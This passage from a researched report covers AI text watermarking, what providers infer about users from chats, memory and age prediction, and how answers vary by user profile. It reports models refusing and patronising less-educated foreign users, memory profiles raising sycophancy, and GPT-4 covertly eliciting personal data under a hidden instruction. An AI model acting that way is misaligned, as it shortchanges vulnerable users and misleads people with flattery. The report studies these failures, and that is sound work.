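Developers have tried to restore the lost variety. TextSeal, another descendant of the Gumbel method, switches at random between two keys. On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral published a method that uses several secret keys. Its paper, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, reports that the method kept variety close to the unmarked model's. textGrain's entropy budget serves the same purpose by leaving some of the draw random even when the key is fixed.

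### Ratings, prose and code

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked answers in Google's Gemini. Thumbs-up rates differed by about 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by about 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. According to Anthropic, people in a separate study who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

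With so many answers rated, a watermark that regularly produced clumsy or confused text would probably have shown up in the ratings. But a user can easily give a thumbs-up to a well-written answer with a wrong date in it, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed that users can even give flattery higher ratings. Google published only overall figures, so a loss of quality confined to code or to one language could go unnoticed. People who rate one answer at a time also can't tell that other users are getting similar ones.

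The experiment also used the non-distortionary setting, which mathematically should cause no change on average. The result is therefore good evidence that Google's software worked as designed in a real product, but it isn't evidence that a green list or a stronger tournament would be as harmless.

No provider has released matching answers from its chatbot with the watermark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public SynthID-Text code on two small open-weight models. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one watermarked answer and one unwatermarked answer from the same seed, the number that starts the random draws. They also generated a second unwatermarked answer from a new seed to see how much two unwatermarked answers normally differ. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

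| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that passed, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so a large rise would suggest less natural writing. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. Another model, rather than people, judged the pairs and rated most of them as ties.

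The 3.1-point drop in the pass rate of Llama's code is harder to explain, because a non-distortionary watermark should leave that rate unchanged on average. The confidence interval excludes zero, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. The drop may come from the particular key used, since the guarantee holds on average over keys, and a single key can happen to favour the wrong token in a few constructions that recur often. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the loss persists. If it does, some part of the software probably doesn't work as the theory assumes.

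A quarter or more of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Anthropic says it doesn't apply its watermark where only one token is correct, but can apply it to arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments in a program. Skipping tokens that have only one correct option should protect code further, but Anthropic hasn't published how much choice the model must have before the watermark is applied.

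Nemecek and colleagues dropped any prompt that produced a refusal, so their experiment can't show whether a watermark affects whether a model refuses. The first few words of an answer often determine whether it is a refusal. In a green-list scheme, if the first token of a refusal is the only green candidate, a *δ* of 2 could raise its probability from 1% to 7%, by the arithmetic above. If that token is red, it would become less likely. A non-distortionary scheme would keep the average refusal rate the same but could still make a refusal more or less likely after a particular phrase.

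Long chains of reasoning are similarly sensitive, since one different token early on can lead to a different solution. If the watermark preserves the odds of each token, it should turn some correct solutions into wrong ones and about as many wrong ones into correct ones. OpenAI's tests are consistent with this. 樊 reports that the company found no meaningful loss in performance when it ran its Astra model with textGrain on several established benchmarks.

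### Short, factual and rewritten text

A watermark that barely affects the answer can also be hard to detect. In the green-list example, 65% of the tokens were green. In a 40-token passage, that share is 26 green tokens, compared with 20 expected by chance, which gives a *z* of only 1.9. With the same share, a passage needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold of *z* = 4. If more predictable wording lowers the share to 55%, it needs 1,600.

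Factual text leaves little room for a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica". *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) names coding as a particularly difficult case for the same reason. Programs are also often short, which makes detection harder. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, the detector separated marked from unmarked code barely better than chance.

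Their detector did better on prose, finding 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI reports much higher rates for textGrain on psychology texts, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. OpenAI found substantially lower rates for mathematics. The two sets of tests used different models, texts and detectors, so these figures don't show which method is better.

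Rewriting weakens the watermark signal quickly because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a scheme uses the four preceding tokens, and someone replaces one token in ten at random. A token keeps its original score only if it and the four before it are unchanged, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If one token in four is replaced, the probability falls to 0.75⁵ = 0.24. In OpenAI's test, detection of 400-token passages also fell steeply, from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

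Preserving variety also makes detection harder. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study texts in which the model's token predictions become more certain as the text gets longer. If the uncertainty (1 minus the probability of the most likely token) shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*q*) in a text of *n* tokens, a detector can find the Gumbel watermark in unedited text as long as *q* is below 1, but textGrain in its basic form requires *q* below ½. They also construct a toy scheme that loses the same amount of entropy as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the limit comes from textGrain's design.

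A watermark detector can also flag text written entirely by a person. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, show how a promised false alarm rate of 1% can mislead. If 90% of possible watermark keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average rate is 1%. But a provider uses one key for everybody, and if that key is among the 10%, the detector will wrongly flag one human text in ten.

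The researchers tested 1,000 keys per scheme on ordinary web text, code and other material. For their own version of textGrain, the average error rate stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above it. For SynthID-Text, they used a detector that sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, as Google's probably does. This detector became unreliable when the new texts differed from the sample, and every key exceeded the advertised error rate on Python code. The researchers did not have access to either company's actual detector, so the real error rates may differ.

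For schemes like textGrain, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold. To keep false alarms at 1% overall, a provider could allow a 0.5% chance of having picked a bad key and a 0.5% false-alarm rate for the other keys. The detector would then flag a text only if a signal that strong would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 times (0.005 × 0.005). More marked texts would go undetected, which seems reasonable when a false alarm could get a student accused of cheating.

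Even a correct detection doesn't establish who wrote the text. Anthropic warns that its watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If someone asks Claude to translate an essay they wrote, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word of it.

### Could a watermark identify the user?

The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message. Its detector tests for one key and returns a score. A provider could instead build a watermark that identifies an account, and Nemecek and colleagues describe two ways to do it.

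In a multi-bit watermark, a short message determines which key or which split of the vocabulary the software uses at each point. A 20-bit message could distinguish about a million accounts, and a 30-bit message about a billion. Instead of encoding a message, the provider could give each customer a separate key and test a leaked text against every key to see which one matched. Readers would not notice either method.

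Tracing text to an account would take stronger evidence than detecting that AI wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold gives three false alarms in 100,000 checks, so checking a passage against a million keys, one per account, would flag about 30 innocent accounts by chance. The provider would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore a longer passage with fewer edits.

A provider that still holds its chat logs has a simpler option, which is to search them for the leaked words. An identifying watermark would add most where the provider had deleted the logs but kept a record of which key belonged to which user.

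There is no documented case of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI doing this with text watermarks. Anthropic says that nothing in its mark or its key would allow anyone to recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector shows only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts. These are the companies' own accounts. An outsider without the keys can't tell whether a company uses one shared key or many separate ones, so checking would require an audit of how the company assigns them.

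### Who marks text in late 2026

Three of the largest providers now have text watermarks in use or on the way:

| Provider | Which text carries the mark | Can the user avoid it? | Who can check for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and web version, since 2024; API unclear | No general switch announced | Google and the testers it admits to its SynthID Detector |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models in its apps, its API and partner clouds, worldwide | No | Approved organisations |
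| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in stages from October 2026; API if the customer turns it on | API customers can leave it off | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google DeepMind announced that it uses SynthID, a watermark it developed, to mark text from the Gemini app and web version. It is unclear from the announcement whether developers who use the Gemini API also receive marked text.

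Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The law gives models from before August 2026 more time, but the company has already added the mark to many of them. On six of the older models, the mark may not appear reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

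OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, partly because people could easily remove it and partly because even a low false-alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging many texts. It reversed that decision when the European rules took effect. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text carries no textGrain mark by default.

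More companies will probably follow. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and IBM. In an article for IBM, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) considers the public's fears misguided. Bergmann notes that Google's use of the same technique since 2024 caused almost no controversy, but that may only be because few Gemini users knew about it.

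In 2025, people suspected ChatGPT of watermarking its text after they found unusual Unicode space characters in some of its answers. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training. They would have made a poor watermark, since anyone can delete them with search and replace. The newer watermarks add no such characters, and users have confirmed this for Claude by inspecting its text character by character.

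## What can a provider learn about a user from their prompts?

A provider rarely needs a watermark to find out who wrote a prompt, because the message usually arrives with an account attached. Over months, the messages also reveal a good deal about the person behind the account. A user profile, meaning the facts and guesses that a provider stores or infers about someone, can draw on four sources:

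- Account and device data: the email address, payment details, language and type of device, and an internet address that gives a rough location.
- Statements: what the user tells the chatbot, such as "I take warfarin".
- Memory: notes and summaries that the software makes from earlier conversations.
- Inferences: what a model can guess from the subject, wording and timing of messages.

Inferences about a user are harder for that user to find or correct than details they typed and roughly remember, such as a date of birth. The provider may not even store these inferences, since a model can make the same guess again whenever it reads the conversation.

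### What a remark about traffic gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining online about a junction on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and is associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 named the city from this comment. The comment also suggests that the writer has a job and is old enough to drive.

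One unusual phrase can outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose that one user in 500 lives in Melbourne, and that people there mention hook turns 1,000 times as often as people elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the clue = odds before it × how much more common the clue is in Melbourne = (1/499) × 1,000 ≈ 2,

which is a probability of about 67%. A second, unrelated clue that is ten times as common in Melbourne raises the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why a long history gives away more than its most revealing message.

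To test how well models can infer personal attributes from text, researchers took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then had nine models guess these attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best: its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers.

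Nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users. The test covered only the 1,066 attributes that the labellers felt fairly sure about, roughly a quarter of the 4,160 that 520 profiles could yield. The comments also came from forums likely to contain personal details. GPT-4 was therefore very good at finding what a careful reader could find, but it would not necessarily be right 85% of the time about a random person.

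Removing names and numbers gave only limited protection. After commercial software had deleted the places, dates, ages and organisations it detected, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%.

A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out users' age, sex and where they lived while acting as a friendly conversation partner. Over 224 conversations, it guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 also played the users and was told not to reveal these facts, so the rate for real people could be quite different.

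### A thousand real chat histories

Chat histories contain things that few people would post on Reddit, such as drafts of letters, worries about money and questions about symptoms. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Most of it concerned work and education, daily habits or state of mind. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages gave an age.

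The researchers then removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Based on the success rates for each group, it guessed the country correctly for roughly 81% of users, the gender for 76% and the age bracket for 52%. Always choosing the most common answer would have been correct for 43%, 66% and 40%. The model's guesses were therefore much better than this baseline for country, but only moderately better for gender and age.

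The country result may be partly due to incomplete cleaning of the messages. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed names of places and organisations, but in their methods section they describe using it only to audit what people disclose. The filter that removed messages did not look for locations. Names of cities or currencies could therefore have remained in the text, and Portuguese alone strongly suggests Brazil.

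The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked about software or finance. It recognized none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as that old. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, usually the United States or Britain, citing their fluent English or technical skill. An advertiser or safety system that relied on these guesses could treat an older engineer in Lahore as a young American.

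The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants, so they could compare chats with older kinds of tracking. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference. Google searches were best for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. A company that holds several of these records can combine them.

Llama-3.3-70B is much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may infer more about a user from the same text. They might also make fewer stereotyped errors, though nobody has repeated the test with them.

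### Does the model keep an estimate of its user?

In the studies above, researchers explicitly asked a model to profile someone, but a chatbot may also estimate a user's traits while answering an ordinary question. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the user went to university.

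Chen, Wu and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model, for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They used synthetic conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different estimate, the chatbot's answers changed. They also built a dashboard that displayed the estimates, and tested it with 19 people.

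The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using any language model's activations. It did about as well:

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Wording alone | Always guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
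| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Social and economic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

The invented users' messages made their attributes obvious, so a probe could succeed by picking up traces of the wording. As Garg points out, the model may still have an internal representation of its user. The steering result is better evidence that it does, because it shows that something in the activations affects the answers, which a classifier trained on the text can't test.

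Artificial cues were a problem in later work too. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes reached 100% accuracy after users had introduced themselves, with or without naming their demographic group. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues built similar probes from sentences that gave such cues outright. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more sentences of that kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

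Holmov and colleagues then tried to read the estimates from natural text. They took about 58,000 items, roughly half real chats and half prompts designed to get around safety rules, and asked three open-weight models multiple-choice questions about each user. They treated each model's answer probabilities as its "beliefs". Next, they compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and gave these to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the copy gave nearly the same answers about the user.

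Probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. The scores measure agreement with the model's own guesses about the user, which may be wrong. Changing the numbers changed the guesses. In Llama-3.1-8B, these changes flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. They also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, so the model's estimates of different attributes aren't fully separate.

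The estimates can also affect safety decisions. When the researchers altered a model's estimate of the user's intentions, the model changed whether it refused the same harmful request. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 45 combinations of model and condition, the internal signal tracked identity cues more closely where recommendations shifted more.

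A provider can read its own model's activations, and Anthropic already does so to detect dangerous requests. None of these studies shows a provider using activations to record a user's age or income. Having a model read the chat log would often be simpler.

### What ChatGPT remembers

Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and it can prevent harm, as the stored note about warfarin would in the painkiller example.

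ChatGPT's memory saves short notes, which users can read and delete in the settings. Since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past conversations more generally, and the list of saved notes does not show everything it takes from them. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a note that came from it.

Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print one of these broader summaries in May 2025. It described Willison's interests and preferred style of answer, and included technical data such as account age and average message length. Willison had also asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, and ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a detail from earlier chats. The model may have invented parts of the summary, but the sign shows that remembered information affected an unrelated answer.

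In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 saved notes from the donated data of 80 ChatGPT users. They found an explicit request to remember or forget something behind only 84 notes (4%), and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

That share may be slightly too high, because the search terms that Dash and colleagues list, such as "remember" and "save", are all English, while 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, used a list of such commands in four languages and allowed for typing errors. But even if Dash and colleagues missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT would have started more than 90% of the notes.

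According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive facts, such as those about health or religion, unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the notes contained information in the categories that European law protects most strictly, and 35% of participants had a note about their health. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on personal data.

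The researchers also found "psychological" information in 52% of notes. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, but much of the information is less intimate than the category's name suggests. The category includes any preference or goal, and even a note that someone had not known what a Gantt chart was.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check ChatGPT's notes about users against what the users had written. It rated 77% of the notes as stating or paraphrasing what the user wrote, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that weren't available to GPT-4o. Even a reasonable inference can be wrong. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, but someone could ask the same thing on behalf of a friend. The paper also describes 84% of the notes as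 directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is less informative, because it is the average share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier notes.

### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI also uses behaviour to decide which version of ChatGPT a person receives. It announced the system for its consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, also lists the general topics of conversation. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change later.

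If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. This version shows no advertisements and limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). When a user's age is uncertain, OpenAI chooses the more restricted version.

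Users can see their age category in the account settings. An adult in the wrong category can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age after verification, so someone who wants to end this analysis of their habits may have to give Persona a selfie or ID. Users can also object by email.

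OpenAI gives no error rate in either document. The best available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, as summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are stuck in the teen version and unhappy about the checks needed to leave it, but doesn't show how common this is.

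As with safety classifiers, even a small error rate can wrongly flag many people, because most users are probably adults. In a hypothetical group of 100 minors and 900 adults, a system that misses 12% of minors correctly identifies 88. If it also misclassifies 5% of adults, it puts 45 adults in the teen version, where they make up about a third of the accounts. OpenAI can reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but then it will miss more minors.

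The case for accepting such errors is that children can lie about their age at sign-up and then receive answers meant for adults. How much age prediction protects them depends on how well the teen version's safeguards work. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One wrote about self-harm for 15 minutes and another for 30 without triggering an alert to the parent. Some other safeguards worked. Better age prediction would not have prevented the missed alerts, because the testers were already using teen accounts.

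### From chats to advertisements and training data

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. When Meta announced the change in October 2025, it offered no separate way to opt out, though people could avoid the assistant or adjust their advertising preferences. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

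Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to target advertisements. Other messages can still reveal the same information. In the Indian group that Zaman and Garimella studied, Llama could often predict people's religion from messages that did not state it. Nobody outside Meta can easily check whether its advertising system learns similar associations.

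Providers can use chats to train their models as well as for advertising. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The data could include health details, biometric data and uploaded files. King and colleagues write "appear" because they found that the policies often left out essential information. The policies also describe what the companies allow themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

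How long providers kept chats varied widely in autumn 2025. Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, and otherwise applied a 30-day retention period. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. OpenAI kept ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, and then normally removed them within 30 days. Companies revise these terms often, and business customers usually get stricter ones.

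ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from training on their conversations by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off doesn't by itself stop ChatGPT from saving memories or OpenAI from storing the conversations.

### Ways to reveal less

Users can reveal less by rewording their prompts. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite personal questions, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that more than 94% of the rewrites kept the sensitive fact from being attributed to the user. The answers may be less useful, though, because good medical advice often depends on who is asking. ChatGPT's temporary chats let users include personal details without adding them to its memory or training data, but OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days.

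Other designs try to keep the provider from reading the messages. WhatsApp announced one, called Private Processing, in April 2025. The phone sends an encrypted request to a sealed-off part of a server, where the model runs. WhatsApp says that even the company can't see the text there. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, from May 2026, is also meant to limit access to what people ask a chatbot.

A user can't confirm from the screen that such a system works as described. Outside researchers need to inspect the software and check that the servers run it, and a hardware flaw could still expose messages. Such a system also makes safety work harder, because a provider that can't read or store conversations will find it harder to investigate fraud or to learn afterwards what its chatbot told someone in a crisis.

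## Do different users get different answers to the same question?

What a provider stores or infers about a user can change the answer, and sometimes it should, as with the saved note about warfarin. Differences between users' answers fall into three kinds:

- Wanted adaptation: the user asked for it, for example by requesting a simpler explanation, or supplied facts that matter to the question.
- Protective restriction: the provider deliberately withholds some material from a group, as in ChatGPT's version for under-18s.
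- Unequal quality: the answer is less accurate, less complete or more flattering because of a trait that has no bearing on the question.

Models sometimes vary their answers with a user's profile when nobody asked them to. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models on explanations for students and found that students whose profiles listed a low income got simpler ones. On one set of problems, GPT-4o mini's explanations for high-income Indian profiles were 0.43 school grades more complex than those for low-income ones. Income doesn't show how much physics a student can follow, so this is closer to unequal quality than to adaptation.

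### How the experiments work

Researchers test this by asking a chatbot the same question, changing one thing about the apparent user, and comparing the answers. They might change a short biography, a name, a dialect or a stored memory. They have to repeat the comparison many times because chatbots choose words partly at random, so answers can differ even when nothing about the user changes.

OpenAI's researchers illustrate the problem with a request for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose men and women each get education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half. In a quarter of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the opposite happens. The researchers therefore subtract the second share from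 the first, which here gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

### Users described as less educated or less fluent

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put biographies before multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. One invented user was a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, Alexei from a Russian village, wrote, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?"

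On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. To isolate education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies. These are the percentages of science questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
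|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 did much worse with all four of these biographies, including the educated American's. But with six other biographies of highly educated people, adapted from those of real PhD students, it scored 89% to 91%, at least as well as with no biography. Its accuracy for an educated American ranged from 67% to 90%, depending on the biography. In the table, only Claude's accuracy drops sharply for one combination of traits.

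Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. It refused to answer 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when no biography was given, 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners. It declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, a question it answered for others. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users.

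Some of these replies suggest that Claude treated the biography as a part to play. One opened with a stage direction about speaking "in simple, broken English" and continued, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model playing a villager may get science questions wrong because the character would, which is a different fault from giving a real villager bad information. Claude's score also depended on the details of the biography, since it scored about 80% on the same questions with two other biographies of less educated Iranians. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results.

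A more recent experiment varied only the English of the request, without using biographies. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took writing requests that real people had typed in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of proficiency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Each extra point for an aspect of the prompt's English, on a four-point scale, went with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's quality, on a five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with an increase of about 0.21 points.

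The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organisation and vocabulary did carry over. Part of the effect may have little to do with bias, because the lowest level for content describes vague or underdeveloped ideas, which give any reader less to work with. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models also do worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on tasks from translation to answering questions.

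### How an average can hide a large loss

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users resemble the less educated Iranian in the table, and Claude answers everyone else as accurately as it does with no biography. The overall accuracy is

0.98 × 95.6 + 0.02 × 69.3 = 95.1%,

only half a point below 95.6%. For the small group, however, wrong answers rise from 4.4 to 30.7 in every 100, about seven times as many.

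A test on 1,000 answers from randomly chosen users would probably miss this 26-point gap. Only about 20 of the answers would go to the affected group, so the gap would shift the overall score by about 0.5 points, less than the 0.7 points it typically moves by chance. Comparing 200 answers from the group with 200 from other users would make the gap unmistakable, but the tester has to know which group to look for.

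### OpenAI's study of names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's first name. They drew on 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent up to January 2024. They generated new answers to the opening messages as if the user had a different first name, then used a language model to compare the answers. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

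The researchers found no significant differences in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between users whose names suggest different genders or races. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of responses overall, after subtracting pairs that reversed the stereotype. But when the researchers looked at 66 common tasks separately, the rate for story writing exceeded 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, reduced the biases to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier size.

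These results are reassuring about names, but a name is a weak clue compared with a biography or months of conversation. The 66 tasks cover only about a third of prompts. Human raters agreed less with the language model about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes, so the figures for race are less certain. OpenAI can't let outsiders repeat the analysis on the same private chats.

### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

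The simplest memory design, which *PersistBench* describes as common in deployed systems, puts every saved note into the prompt, whether or not it concerns the question. When a user asks whether they treated a friend badly, the prompt can therefore include a note about the user's values.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, who sent 90 messages each on average. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They gave the models either no information about the student, the student's chats, or a memory profile that the researchers had produced from those chats. An answer counted as too agreeable if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

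| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with chats (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had far more effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the facts about the user. Consistent with this, unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

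Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta with 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages meant to get a model to endorse a doubtful claim, each aimed at a particular fictional person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

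Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the increase depends on the profile matching the message. The increase also shrank when a long conversation separated the two, which fits the finding in "Position is Power" that it matters where information about a user appears. How open the user seemed to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. That 20-point gap is nearly three times the average effect of a profile.

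### Political answers

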